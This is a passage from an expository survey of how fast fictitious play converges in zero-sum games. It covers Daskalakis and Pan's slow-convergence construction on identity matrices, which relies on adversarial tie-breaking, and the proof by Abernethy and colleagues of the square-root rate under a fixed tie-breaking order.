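| Gap | Height | Fewest changes | Longest possible average run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t^{-1/2}$ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 rounds |
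| $t^{-1/3}$ | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 rounds |
| $t^{-1/4}$ | about 32,000 | about 32,000 | about 32 rounds |

Frequent changes are necessary for slow convergence but do not guarantee it. In matching pennies, if the players always switch at a tie, their runs never lengthen, but the gap is only $2/t$ because the changes after the first add no overshoot.

### Continuous time

Overshooting happens because the players move in whole rounds. Brown also considered a continuous version of fictitious play, in which the players adjust at every instant. In the form that van Strien (2009), in *Hamiltonian flows with random-walk behavior originating from zero-sum games and fictitious play*, uses, the row player's average strategy $p$ follows

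$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{1}{t}\,\big(b(t)-p\big),$$

where $b(t)$ is a best response to the column player's average. The column player's average follows the matching equation. The clock starts at time 1, with some pair of strategies already in place.

Harris (1998), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Continuous-Time Fictitious Play*, proved that the gap shrinks at the rate $1/t$ in continuous time. Brown had given only a heuristic argument for convergence. Harris's proof became the standard reference, but it relies on Lyapunov functions, a technical tool for proving that a process settles down. *Continuous fictitious play in zero-sum games* gives a simpler proof of convergence. Ewerhart and Valkanova (2016), in *Fictitious Play in Networks*, extended the $1/t$ rate to networks of two-person games in which all the players' payoffs together sum to zero. The rate does not depend on the network's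 size.

For a symmetric game, the calculation is again short. In terms of totals, the count vector moves in the direction of the current best response, $dz/dt=b$, so the scores change at the rate $Ab$. If several actions are tied for the lead and the players mix them, each action in the mix must stay level with the height, which means that its score rises exactly as fast as $H$. Averaging over the mix gives

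$$\frac{dH}{dt}=b^\top A b=0 .$$

The last step holds because $b^\top Ab$ is a number, so it equals its transpose, $b^\top A^\top b=-b^\top Ab$, and must be zero. The height therefore stays constant, and the gap is this constant times $2/t$. Abernethy and colleagues (2019) treat general games by stacking the two players' count vectors into one, which again produces a skew-symmetric matrix. The conserved quantity is then the numerator of the duality gap.

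Researchers call this quantity the energy, by analogy with physics. Van Strien made the analogy precise by tracking only the direction from the equilibrium to the players' current strategies, ignoring the distance. That direction follows a Hamiltonian flow, which describes the motion of a frictionless mechanical system. *Piecewise Linear Hamiltonian Flows Associated to Zero-Sum Games* (2010) compares this part of the motion to spherical coordinates. In a 2-by-2 game with a mixed equilibrium, the direction cycles around a four-sided figure. In one of van Strien's 3-by-3 examples, players who start from a typical point switch actions erratically, but the gap still shrinks like $1/t$, so a disorderly sequence of actions does not by itself cause slow convergence.

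Ordinary fictitious play approximates the continuous process with the forward Euler method, taking one full step at a time in the current direction. While the leader stays the same, the continuous process moves in a straight line, so the step is exact and the height does not change. If the leader changes partway through a step, the continuous process turns at the tie, but the discrete one keeps its direction until the step ends. This overshoot can raise the height but never lower it, because the largest of several scores is a convex function of the counts. All the growth in height therefore comes from overshooting, as *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) also explains.

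According to Markakis and Santorinaios, Harris claimed that discrete play would converge as fast as continuous play. The heads-first run of matching pennies is a counterexample, since its gap is of order $1/\sqrt t$. However, the always-switching run and the continuous process both have a gap of exactly $2/t$ if the players start on heads. Wang adds that Harris's argument for the discrete case is asymptotic and gives no rate for a finite number of rounds.

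Other ways of discretising the process may converge faster. A backward step, in which each player responds to the position after the step, can only lower the energy, but players generally can't take one because they would need to know the opponent's next move. Optimistic fictitious play approximates a backward step by counting the opponent's latest action twice, which amounts to predicting that the opponent will repeat it. In Abernethy and colleagues' 2019 experiments, it seemed to converge at the rate $1/t$. Alternating play, Brown's original version, corresponds to a method that should conserve energy better than the forward step, but it still appeared to converge at $1/\sqrt t$.

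### Regret and follow-the-leader

The same numerator appears in the theory of online learning, which studies how to choose actions repeatedly without knowing what payoffs will come. A player's regret after $T$ rounds is the payoff of the best fixed action in hindsight minus the payoff actually earned. Let $P$ be the total that the column player has paid the row player. Then

$$\underbrace{\max_i (Ay_T)_i-P}_{\text{row player's regret}}\;+\;\underbrace{P-\min_j (A^\top x_T)_j}_{\text{column player's regret}}\;=\;T\cdot\mathrm{Gap}\!\left(\frac{x_T}{T},\frac{y_T}{T}\right).$$

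The payments cancel, so the duality gap is the total regret divided by the number of rounds. Karlin's conjecture is therefore equivalent to the claim that fictitious play has total regret at most of order $\sqrt T$. In a symmetric game with equal play, the total regret is $2H_T$.

Follow-the-leader is the rule of always choosing the action with the best total payoff so far. In fictitious play, both players use this rule. It can do very badly against an arbitrary opponent. An alternating sequence of payoffs is enough to make it fail, and Abernethy and colleagues credit Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala with a precise example of such a failure.

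Suppose that in round 1, action A yields 1/2 and action B yields 0. In each later round, one action yields 1 and the other yields 0, with B yielding 1 in round 2 and the two alternating after that. The learner plays A in round 2 because A's total is ahead by 1/2, but B yields the 1. B's total is then ahead by 1/2, so the learner plays B in round 3, but A yields the 1. This pattern repeats, so the learner gains nothing after round 1. After 101 rounds, always playing A would have gained 50.5, while the learner has at most 0.5. The regret is therefore at least 50, and it grows by about 1/2 per round.

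If regret grew in proportion to $T$, the duality gap would not shrink to zero, which Robinson's theorem rules out when both players follow the leader. The opponent in the example is unconstrained, so it can reverse the payoffs every round. In fictitious play the opponent also follows the leader, and can change action only when its own scores cross. Abernethy and colleagues suggest that the payoff sequences the players generate for each other may be "easier" than the worst case. But Robinson's theorem shows only that total regret grows more slowly than $T$, so regret could still grow faster than $\sqrt T$.

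### Perturbed and regularised versions

Small modifications of follow-the-leader guarantee regret of order $\sqrt T$ against every opponent. Follow-the-perturbed-leader, due to Kalai and Vempala, adds random noise to the totals before picking the largest. In the example above, the totals of A and B never differ by more than 1/2. Noise of size about $\sqrt T$ is much larger than this difference, so the learner picks each action about half the time and earns nearly 1/2 per round, almost as much as the best fixed action.

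Follow-the-regularised-leader chooses a mixed strategy directly. It maximises

$$\langle p,\ \text{total payoffs so far}\rangle\;-\;w\,\phi(p),$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ means the average of the totals under the probabilities $p$. The penalty $\phi$ is a strictly convex function that discourages extreme strategies, and $w$ is its weight. With $w=0$ this is follow-the-leader. With a larger weight, one round's payoffs can move the strategy only by an amount of order $1/w$, so being one round behind costs about that much per round, or $T/w$ in total. The penalty also has a cost, of order $w$, because it keeps the learner away from the best action. Setting $w=\sqrt T$ makes both costs of order $\sqrt T$.

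These guarantees hold whatever the opponent does, so they apply to both players of any zero-sum game. The total regret is then of order $\sqrt T$, and dividing by $T$ gives a gap of order $T^{-1/2}$, with the same exponent for every payoff matrix. This made Karlin's conjecture look plausible. Abernethy and colleagues (2026) describe the two families as smoothed or regularised variants of fictitious play, and it was reasonable to hope that fictitious play would converge at the same rate without the smoothing. But many of the guarantees came after Karlin's book, so they explain the conjecture's later appeal better than its origin.

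The regret proofs for regularised methods do not apply to fictitious play, because they rely on the strategy changing only slightly from one round to the next, and fictitious play jumps from one pure action to another. However, fictitious play does not require tuning a regularisation weight, which in the regularised methods must grow with the number of rounds.

Some games need less regularisation than the general theory requires. Lazarsfeld and colleagues studied gradient descent, the version in which $\phi(p)$ is half the squared length of $p$, with a constant weight instead of one that grows like $\sqrt T$. They proved that in the $n$-action generalisations of rock-paper-scissors, total regret is still of order $\sqrt T$ from almost every starting strategy shared by both players, if the weight is small enough. A small weight makes gradient descent behave much like fictitious play. In their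 simulations, this lightly regularised version had lower regret than the version with its weight tuned to the number of rounds.

### Almost greedy fictitious play

In June 2026, Markakis and Santorinaios changed a different part of the procedure, the weight given to each new best response. The usual weight in the players' average strategies is $1/(t+1)$. Their greedy version keeps the same best responses but gives them the weight $\eta$ between 0 and 1 that minimizes the duality gap of the new pair of strategies. Both players use the same weight, and finding it requires knowing both strategies.

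If the best responses stay the same after the step, the new gap is $1-\eta$ times the old one. With $\eta=1/(t+1)$, this is the earlier result that the numerator stays constant between changes. A larger weight reduces the gap faster, but a large enough weight changes the best responses. As a function of the weight, the gap is convex and piecewise linear, and its slope can change only where two actions tie. The greedy step therefore usually stops at a tie, while ordinary fictitious play would often step past it.

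Stopping at ties also creates a problem. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with rock. The best response is paper, and the best weight is 2/3, which leaves each player with 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper and reduces the gap from 2 to 2/3. Paper and scissors are now equally good responses. If the tie-breaking rule picks paper again, any further step raises the gap, so the best weight is zero and the procedure is stuck. In the reported run, rounding errors of a few billionths pushed it past such ties by chance. Almost greedy fictitious play moves past ties deliberately by requiring a weight of at least some small $\delta>0$.

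Markakis and Santorinaios state that for small enough $\delta$ the gap falls at the rate $O(1/(\kappa_A T))$ until it is of order $\sqrt{\delta/\kappa_A}$. The number $\kappa_A$ depends on the game and compares the lead of the best responses over the next-best actions with the size of the gap. If this lead is at least $\kappa_A$ times the gap $\psi$, every two steps reduce the gap to at most

$$\psi-\tfrac14\kappa_A\psi^2 .$$

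Then $1/\psi$ grows by at least $\kappa_A/4$ every two steps, which gives the $1/T$ rate. The floor arises because a forced step of size $\delta$ can raise the gap by up to $2\delta$, which outweighs the progress once the gap is small.

The proof as written defines $\kappa_A$ as the largest ratio of lead to gap, but the argument needs a lower bound on that ratio. Using the smallest ratio instead would not help, because near a tie the lead can be arbitrarily small while the gap is still large. The authors also say they could not bound $\kappa_A$. The evidence for the $1/T$ rate is therefore mainly experimental.

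In those experiments the gap did fall roughly like $1/T$ in rock-paper-scissors. With $\delta=10^{-4}$ it levelled off slightly below $\sqrt\delta=0.01$. In random games with normally distributed payoffs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap fell roughly like $n/T$ for $n=50$ and $n=500$. Each step takes longer than in ordinary fictitious play because the method searches for the best weight, but in a 50-by-50 game it already reached a gap of $10^{-3}$ sooner. To reach $10^{-4}$, ordinary fictitious play took about 195 seconds on a home computer and the new method just over 4.

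The comparison does not test Karlin's conjecture, since the conjecture fixes the weights at $1/(t+1)$. Markakis and Santorinaios suggest that the comparison could still help with random games, for which they consider the conjecture open. If someone proved a rate for the almost greedy version on random games, it might be possible to bound how much error the fixed weights add relative to that version.

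## The identity matrix: slow convergence through hostile tie-breaking

A gap that shrinks more slowly than $t^{-1/2}$ requires the best response to keep changing often, even after the scores have grown large. Daskalakis and Pan proved that this can happen in a very simple game, the $n$-by-$n$ identity matrix $I_n$. For every $n\ge 2$, fictitious play on $I_n$ can have a duality gap of order $t^{-1/n}$ if the players may break ties however they like. This matches Karlin's rate when $n=2$ and is slower for every $n\ge 3$.

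The matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Each player picks a number from 1 to $n$, and the column player pays 1 if the numbers match. In the only equilibrium, both players choose every number with equal probability, and the value of the game is $1/n$.

The scores in this game are just the opponent's counts. Row $i$ would have earned 1 each time the column player chose $i$, so its score is the column player's count of $i$. In the same way, the score of column $j$ is the row player's count of $j$. The row player therefore picks the number that the column player has used most, and the column player picks the number that the row player has used least. With count vectors $x$ for the row player and $y$ for the column player,

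$$\mathrm{Gap}=\frac{\max_i y_i-\min_j x_j}{t}.$$

### Two actions

For $n=2$, Daskalakis and Pan use the run on $I_2$ described earlier, in which a player who faces a tie always repeats the action just played. The table shows the first 30 rounds, leaving out those in which only the counts change.

| After round | Row counts | Column counts | Numerator of the gap | Next choice, if tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
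| 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 1 | column player repeats 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 3 | 2 | |
| 6 | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 2 | row player repeats 2 |
| 7 | 1, 6 | 4, 3 | 3 | |
| 12 | 6, 6 | 9, 3 | 3 | column player repeats 1 |
| 13 | 7, 6 | 10, 3 | 4 | |
| 20 | 14, 6 | 10, 10 | 4 | row player repeats 1 |
| 21 | 15, 6 | 10, 11 | 5 | |
| 30 | 15, 15 | 10, 20 | 5 | column player repeats 2 |

The numerator rises by 1 after each tie and at no other time. If the tied player switched instead, the numerator would not change.

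The row counts are equal after $t=2k(2k-1)$ rounds, when the gap is $(2k-1)/t=1/(2k)$. For $k=3$, this happens at round 30, with a gap of $5/30=1/6$. It next happens at round 56, with a gap of $7/56=1/8$.

The ties become rarer because the column player needs more rounds to level the column counts each time. The counts are 6 apart after round 12 and 10 apart after round 30. By Robinson's bound, no game with two actions per player can converge at a slower rate than this.

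### A phase with three actions

The two-action sequence gains most of its error early. The numerator reaches 5 after 21 rounds, but it does not reach 10 until round 91. If the players could restart the sequence after 30 rounds and keep the existing error, they would reach 10 much sooner. A third action lets them do this, although restarting takes some extra rounds.

Daskalakis and Pan divide play on $I_3$ into phases (they call them epochs), each of which begins with level row counts. One phase begins after round 30. Its counts are easiest to follow in a table:

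| After round | Row counts | Column counts | Numerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10, 10, 10 | 6, 15, 9 | 5 |
| 45 | 10, 25, 10 | 15, 15, 15 | 5 |
| 75 | 25, 25, 25 | 25, 15, 35 | 10 |

For the first 15 rounds, the row player plays action 2, the column player's most frequent choice. The column player plays action 1 nine times and action 3 six times, in any order, which brings its counts of both up to 15. Both actions are best responses throughout, because the row player's counts of actions 1 and 3 stay at 10. The numerator does not change during these rounds.

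All the column player's counts are now 15, and the row player has used actions 1 and 3 equally often, so between these two actions it is as if the game had just begun. For the next 30 rounds the players repeat the two-action sequence from the first table, with actions 1 and 3 in place of 1 and 2. Neither player uses action 2 in these rounds. The row player has no reason to return to it, since the column player's count of it stays at 15 while the largest count rises. The column player avoids it because the row player has already used it 25 times.

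The copy adds 15 to each of the row player's two lower counts. It adds 10 and 20 to the column player's counts of actions 1 and 3. The new numerator is

$$(15+20)-(10+15)=(15-10)+(20-15)=5+5 .$$

The first 5 existed before the copy began, and the two-action sequence produces the second by itself in 30 rounds. Robinson's proof contains the same sum for a block of rounds in which some action is idle. She used it to bound the error such a block can add, whereas Daskalakis and Pan build a sequence of plays that keeps adding that error.

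After round 75 the row counts are level again and the next phase can begin. Action 3 is now the column player's most frequent choice, so it has the role that action 2 had before. Renumbering the actions in the same way for both players leaves the identity matrix unchanged, so the argument does not depend on which action is most frequent.

### Padding

The number of catch-up rounds depends on the numerator. Call the numerator $G$ and the number of catch-up rounds $R$. At the start of a phase, each row count is $t/3$ and the largest column count is $t/3+G$. The three column counts add up to $t$, so bringing them all up to the largest takes

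$$R=3\Big(\frac t3+G\Big)-t=3G$$

rounds. In the phase above, $G=5$ and $R=15$.

During the catch-up, the row player uses one action $R$ times, so the copy must raise each of the other two row counts by exactly $R$ for the counts to be level at the end. But the two-action sequence has level row counts only when each count has the form $k(2k-1)$ (1, 6, 15, 28, 45, ...). The phase from round 30 meets this condition because it has $R=15$, but the next phase, which starts with $G=10$, has $R=30$ and does not.

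Daskalakis and Pan solve this by starting with a padding sequence in which a player who faces a tie always switches, as in the fast run of matching pennies that had a gap of $2/t$. The numerator stays at 1, so padding adds almost no error, but the row counts are equal much more often. They are equal at every odd value if the players choose different actions in the first round, and at every even value from 2 on if they choose the same action.

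Suppose the padding stops when the row counts are both $l$. The column counts are then $l-1$ and $l+1$. After two rounds of the main sequence, the row counts are 1 and 1 and the column counts are 0 and 2. The padded counts are all $l-1$ higher, which doesn't change any best response, so the players can continue the main sequence from its third round.

For $R=30$ they pad until the row counts are both 3, which takes six rounds. They then play rounds 3 to 56 of the main sequence, which add 27 to each row count. The copy ends after 60 rounds, when both row counts are 30, and adds 7 to the numerator. Padding alone would have added only 1.

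### How the gains add up

To begin, the row player plays actions 1, 2 and 3 in turn while the column player plays 2, 3 and 3. This gives row counts of 1, 1, 1 and column counts of 0, 1, 2, and the first phase can start. Following the construction from there gives these figures:

| Phase begins after round | Numerator | Gap | Catch-up rounds | Added to the numerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |
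| 12 | 2 | 0.167 | 6 | 3 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.167 | 15 | 5 |
| 75 | 10 | 0.133 | 30 | 7 |
| 165 | 17 | 0.103 | 51 | 9 |
| 318 | 26 | 0.082 | 78 | 11 |
| 552 | 37 | 0.067 | 111 | 13 |

The two-action sequence also has equal row counts after round 552, where $k=12$. Its gap is then 23/552 = 1/24, or about 0.042.

The rate follows from two facts about a phase that starts with numerator $G$. It lasts $R+2R=9G$ rounds, and it adds about $\sqrt{6G}$ to the numerator, because a two-action sequence of $2R$ rounds produces an error of about $\sqrt{2R}$. When a quantity grows by a multiple of its own square root at each step, its square root grows by a roughly constant amount. After $i$ phases, therefore, $G$ is of order $i^2$. The phases have lengths of order $1,4,9,\dots,i^2$, which add up to a total of order $i^3$. So

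$$G=\Theta(t^{2/3}),\qquad \mathrm{Gap}=\frac{G}{t}=\Theta(t^{-1/3}) .$$

With the constants included, $G\approx1.5\,i^2$ and $t\approx4.5\,i^3$, so the gap is about $0.55\,t^{-1/3}$. At round 552 this formula gives 0.067, which matches the table.

The restarts make convergence slower than $t^{-1/2}$. In the two-action game, the time between ties grows in proportion to the numerator, but in the three-action game each copy starts from level scores and its ties are close together at first, however large the numerator already is.

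### The general induction

The same construction takes $I_n$ to $I_{n+1}$. The induction assumes that for every whole number $R$ there is a sequence of plays on $I_n$ that lasts $nR$ rounds, ends with every row count equal to $R$, and has a numerator of order $R^{(n-1)/n}$. The sequence may be different for each $R$, but the constants must not depend on $R$.

A phase on $I_{n+1}$ starts with level row counts and numerator $G$. It proceeds as follows:

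1. For $R=(n+1)G$ rounds, the row player repeats the column player's most frequent action. The column player brings all the other counts up to the same level.
2. For $nR$ rounds, both players leave that action alone and copy the sequence for $I_n$ on the remaining $n$ actions.
3. The row counts are then level again, and the numerator has grown by whatever the copy produced.

If phase $i$ starts after $t_i$ rounds with numerator $G_i$, then

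$$G_{i+1}=G_i+\Theta\!\left(\big((n+1)G_i\big)^{(n-1)/n}\right),\qquad t_{i+1}=t_i+(n+1)^2G_i .$$

The first equation makes $G_i$ grow like $i^n$, and the second then makes $t_i$ grow like $i^{n+1}$. The gap is of order $1/i$, which is $t^{-1/(n+1)}$.

To continue the induction, the sequence on $I_{n+1}$ must also be able to stop with all row counts equal to any required number. Daskalakis and Pan give padding sequences for every size of game. These sequences have a numerator of 1 whenever the row counts are equal, and together they can make the counts equal after any multiple of $n+1$ rounds. As before, the players pad first and then join the main sequence.

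The rate holds in every round, including those in the middle of a phase. The numerator never falls, so during a phase it stays between its starting and ending values. The round number also grows by at most a constant factor from the start of one phase to the start of the next, so the bounds at the start of phases carry over to the rounds between them.

On $I_n$, then, fictitious play can take on the order of $\varepsilon^{-n}$ rounds to reach a gap of $\varepsilon$, which is exponential in the number of actions. The theorem also rules out weakening the strong conjecture by replacing the exponent 1/2 with a smaller constant. For any $c>0$, fictitious play can converge more slowly than $t^{-c}$ on an identity matrix with more than $1/c$ actions on each side.

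### The role of the ties

Every step of the construction uses ties, and the players must resolve similar ties differently at different times. After rounds 6, 18 and 45 of the three-action example, all three column counts are equal, so the row player may choose any action. To follow the construction, the row player must avoid action 3 after round 6, action 1 after round 18 and action 2 after round 45. With a fixed order of preference, the row player would choose the same action all three times, including the one time the construction excludes it.

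The column player has the same problem during the catch-up. Actions 1 and 3 are tied in every round from 31 to 45, and the column player has to choose one of them nine times and the other six times. If the column player always broke ties in favor of the lower-numbered action, they would choose action 1 for ten rounds in a row. If the row player did the same, action 1 would then take the lead with action 3 still seven points behind. The players could not start a fresh copy of the two-action sequence because the scores would not be level. A player who broke ties at random would have to produce the exact split in every phase, and the probability of doing that forever is zero.

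The copy also depends on the history. Players switch at ties during the padding and repeat their last action at ties afterwards. The length of the padding depends on the numerator at the start of the phase. Wang calls this a "time-varying adaptive tie-breaking rule".

The theorem therefore refutes only the strong conjecture. It shows that some runs on the identity matrix are very slow, but not that breaking ties in a fixed order or at random would produce one. Abernethy and colleagues proved in 2019 that with a fixed order, fictitious play on this matrix converges at the rate $t^{-1/2}$.

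### Comparison with Robinson's bound

For an $n$-by-$n$ game, Robinson's exponent is $1/(2n-2)$, and Daskalakis and Pan's exponent for the identity matrix is $1/n$. The table shows how many rounds are needed for a gap of 0.1, ignoring constants.

| Actions per player | Exponent on $I_n$ | Robinson's exponent | Rounds on $I_n$ | Rounds allowed by Robinson's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 100 | 100 |
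| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/8 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/18 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{18}$ |

The difference comes from how the two inductions change the size of the game. Robinson removes one row or one column at a time, and each removal adds 1 to the denominator of the exponent, so going from $n$ to $n+1$ actions per player adds 2. Daskalakis and Pan add a row and a column together, which adds only 1. Markakis and Santorinaios describe the two bounds as essentially matching. This is fair in that both exponents shrink in proportion to $1/n$, but the numbers of rounds they imply differ greatly.

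No bound that holds for arbitrary tie-breaking can improve much on Robinson's, so any proof of Karlin's rate for a large class of games must assume something about how the players break ties or about the payoffs.

### Fictitious play as an account of equilibrium behaviour

Game theorists have also valued fictitious play as an explanation of how people might reach an equilibrium. Daskalakis and Pan quote Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who called Brown's results "quite illuminating from a substantive point of view" in their textbook *Games and Decisions*. Luce and Raiffa imagined two people who play a game repeatedly, each trying to exploit the other's past play. They thought that even if the game is too complicated to analyse, experience might lead the players to a statistical equilibrium with an average return close to the value of the game.

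Daskalakis and Pan think their counterexample casts doubt on this explanation. If convergence can take a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions, players may never get near equilibrium in a realistic time. This objection is more serious than the one Brandt and colleagues raised, because the players in their games took very long to use an equilibrium action but had almost nothing to gain by switching. Here the possible gain remains large. With ten actions, the value of the game is 0.1, and a gap of that size can persist for about $10^{10}$ rounds, ignoring constants.

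How much doubt this counterexample casts on Karlin's conjecture depends on whether players would ever break ties this way. Neither player benefits from doing so, and they would have to coordinate their choices over longer and longer phases. In Daskalakis and Pan's preliminary simulations, play appeared to converge at the square-root rate when the players broke ties at random, both on the identity matrices and in games with random payoffs.

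However, ties recur in this game. Whenever a player has used every action equally often, that player's frequencies are exactly the equilibrium strategy, and every action is a best response for the other player. In the three-action example, the row player is exactly at equilibrium after round 30, the column player after round 45 and the row player again after round 75. Each time, the other player's choices can drift away from equal frequencies without any immediate loss. An account of equilibrium based on best responses therefore also needs an assumption about what people do when they are indifferent.

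Daskalakis and Pan asked whether some tie-breaking rule would make Karlin's conjecture true for all zero-sum games. Wang's game has since nearly ruled out such a rule, because it has no ties after the first round and a tie-breaking rule could help there only by choosing the first action.

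## Diagonal matrices: the conjectured rate under a fixed tie-breaking order

In 2019 Abernethy and colleagues showed that Karlin's conjecture holds for every diagonal matrix with positive entries, including the identity matrix, if each player breaks ties by a fixed order. They published the result at the ACM-SIAM Symposium on Discrete Algorithms in 2021 and called it the first improvement on Robinson's bound for games 3-by-3 or larger.

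### The game and the theorem

In a diagonal game, the row player's payoff is $d_i>0$ if both players choose action $i$, and zero if their actions differ. The identity matrix is the case where every $d_i$ is 1.

With count vectors $x$ for the row player and $y$ for the column player, the score of row $i$ is $d_iy_i$ and the score of column $i$ is $d_ix_i$. The row player picks a row with the largest score, and the column player picks a column with the smallest. At equilibrium all these scores are equal, so both players use action $i$ with probability proportional to $1/d_i$. If the diagonal entries are 1, 2 and 4, the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the value of the game is 4/7.

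Let $a$ be the largest diagonal entry. The theorem states that if each player has a fixed order of preference among tied actions, then

$$\mathrm{Gap}\!\left(\frac{x_t}{t},\frac{y_t}{t}\right)\le\frac{8a}{\sqrt t}\qquad\text{for all } t\ge1 .$$

The two players may use different tie-breaking orders. The bound depends neither on the number of actions $n$ nor on the smaller entries. On any identity matrix, 6,400 rounds are enough for a gap of 0.1. But the value of that game is $1/n$, so a gap of 0.1 exceeds the value when $n > 10$. The bound guarantees a gap of at most a tenth of the value after $6{,}400\,n^2$ rounds.

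### Three actions with a fixed order

The table shows fictitious play on the 3-by-3 identity matrix when both players break ties by choosing the lowest-numbered action. Each row covers one run, a stretch of rounds in which neither player changes action. The numerator is the duality gap multiplied by the number of rounds, as before.

| Rounds | Row plays | Column plays | Row counts after | Column counts after | Numerator after |
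|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 1 | 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3, 1, 0 | 1, 3, 0 | 3 |
| 5–8 | 2 | 3 | 3, 5, 0 | 1, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 9–11 | 3 | 3 | 3, 5, 3 | 1, 3, 7 | 4 |
| 12–17 | 3 | 1 | 3, 5, 9 | 7, 3, 7 | 4 |
| 18–20 | 1 | 1 | 6, 5, 9 | 10, 3, 7 | 5 |
| 21–28 | 1 | 2 | 14, 5, 9 | 10, 11, 7 | 6 |
| 29–33 | 2 | 2 | 14, 10, 9 | 10, 16, 7 | 7 |
| 34–43 | 2 | 3 | 14, 20, 9 | 10, 16, 17 | 8 |
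| 44–48 | 3 | 3 | 14, 20, 14 | 10, 16, 22 | 8 |
| 49–60 | 3 | 1 | 14, 20, 26 | 22, 16, 22 | 8 |

The players match for a while, then the column player moves to the next of the three actions, and eventually the row player follows. The runs without a match last 2, 4, 6, … rounds. The numerator rises by 4 each time the players go around all three actions. The gap is therefore roughly $1.09/\sqrt t$.

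With hostile tie-breaking, the gap on the same matrix was about 0.067 after 552 rounds. With a fixed order it is 25/552, or about 0.045. The first gap is only about 1.5 times the second at that point, but after a million rounds the two rates give gaps of about 0.0055 and 0.0011, a factor of five.

### Why the row player always follows

Abernethy and colleagues first prove that every diagonal game has this pattern of pursuit.

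Suppose both players play action $i$. Each round, the row player's score for $i$ rises by $d_i$ and the other row scores don't change, so the row player keeps playing $i$. The column player's score for $i$ also rises, but the column player wants a low score and eventually switches to some action $j$ whose score is lower.

Now the row player is on $i$ and the column player on $j$. Only column $i$'s score changes, and it gets worse, so no new column can become a best response and $j$ remains one. Other columns may be tied with $j$, but the column player chose $j$ over them a round earlier and, under a fixed order, does so again.

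Meanwhile only row $j$'s score changes, rising by $d_j$ each round. The row player can therefore switch only to $j$, which makes the players match again.

A stage consists of a matching run and the run after it (the paper's term is "sync-split pair"). If the players don't match in round 1, the first stage starts a few rounds later.

### The weight of an action

The proof then has to show that stages get longer as the numerator grows. Write $G$ for the numerator. For each action, the authors track a quantity they call its weight:

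$$w_i=\frac{G}{d_i}+x_i-y_i .$$

Multiplying by $d_i$ and writing out $G$ shows what it measures:

$$d_iw_i=\Big[\max_k d_ky_k-d_iy_i\Big]+\Big[d_ix_i-\min_k d_kx_k\Big].$$

The two brackets measure how far action $i$ is from being a best response for the row player and for the column player. So a weight is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the action is a best response for both players.

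While both players choose $i$, the counts $x_i$ and $y_i$ rise together, so the weights change only if $G$ does. While the row player chooses $i$ and the column player chooses $j$, each round also moves one unit of weight from $j$ to $i$. The stage ends when both players choose $j$, and by then the weight of $j$ must be zero. The run without a match therefore lasts at least $w_j$ rounds, where $w_j$ is the weight of $j$ at the start of the stage. Any rise in $G$ adds to the weight that has to be moved, so if $G$ rises by $\varepsilon$ over the stage, the run lasts exactly $w_j+\varepsilon/d_j$ rounds.

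The example shows this at the start of each stage:

| Stage starts after round | Both players on | Numerator | Weights of 1, 2, 3 | Next action | Rounds without a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4, 0, 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 6, 6, 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 17 | 1 | 4 | 0, 6, 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 28 | 2 | 6 | 10, 0, 8 | 3 | 10 |
| 43 | 3 | 8 | 12, 12, 0 | 1 | 12 |

### From the weights to the square root

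Over a stage that takes the players from $i$ to $j$, the weights change as follows:

- The weight of $j$ falls to zero.
- The weight of $i$, which was zero, becomes the old weight of $j$ plus $\varepsilon/d_i+\varepsilon/d_j$.
- The weight of every other action $k$ rises by $\varepsilon/d_k$.

The weight that $j$ loses thus passes to $i$, and every weight, including the one that moved, has grown by at least $\varepsilon/a$. Summing this growth over all the stages so far shows that at the start of any stage, every action except the one being played has a weight of at least $(G-G_1)/a$, where $G_1$ is the numerator at the start of the first stage. The stage must last at least that long, whichever action comes next.

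Each stage also raises the numerator by at most $2a$, because the players change actions twice per stage and each change adds at most $a$ in a diagonal game.

Suppose $G$ starts near zero and rises by the full $2a$ in every stage. At the start of stage $k$, $G$ is about $2a(k-1)$, so the stage lasts at least $2(k-1)$ rounds. The first $K$ stages therefore take at least about $K^2$ rounds and bring $G$ to about $2aK$, so after $t$ rounds $G$ is at most about $2a\sqrt t$. If some stages raise $G$ by less, it needs more stages to reach the same height and so grows more slowly. Dividing the bound by $t$ gives Karlin's rate. The opening rounds, the unfinished stage and rounding raise the constant to 8.

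### Where adversarial tie-breaking gets around the proof

The proof needs the fixed order when the players are on different actions and the column player has several equally good columns, because the column player must then repeat its previous choice. Under adversarial tie-breaking, the column player can switch between the tied columns. Several row scores can then catch up with the leading score at the same time, and the row player can also choose freely at the resulting tie.

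Daskalakis and Pan's three-action run does this in its catch-up rounds. After round 45, the row counts are 10, 25 and 10, the column counts are all 15, and the numerator is 5, so the weights are 0, 15 and 0.

On the identity matrix the weights always add up to $nG$, here $3\times5=15$. A fixed order spreads this total over all the actions except the current one. The adversarial rule has put all of it on action 2, so actions 1 and 3 are both best responses for both players even though $G$ is already 5. The players can therefore go back to short runs.

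The proof doesn't cover random tie-breaking either, since the player may also switch between tied columns. The evidence for that part of the weak conjecture on the identity matrix was still Daskalakis and Pan's simulations.

### A matching lower bound

Abernethy and colleagues also prove that the exponent 1/2 cannot be improved for the identity matrix. If both players start with a single action and break ties by fixed orders, the gap is at least of order $1/(n\sqrt t)$.

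The proof depends on when the numerator rises. All scores are whole numbers, so each change of action raises it by 0 or 1. As in matching pennies, the numerator stays the same if the player prefers the new action and switches at the tie. It rises by 1 if the player prefers the old action and plays it for an extra round.

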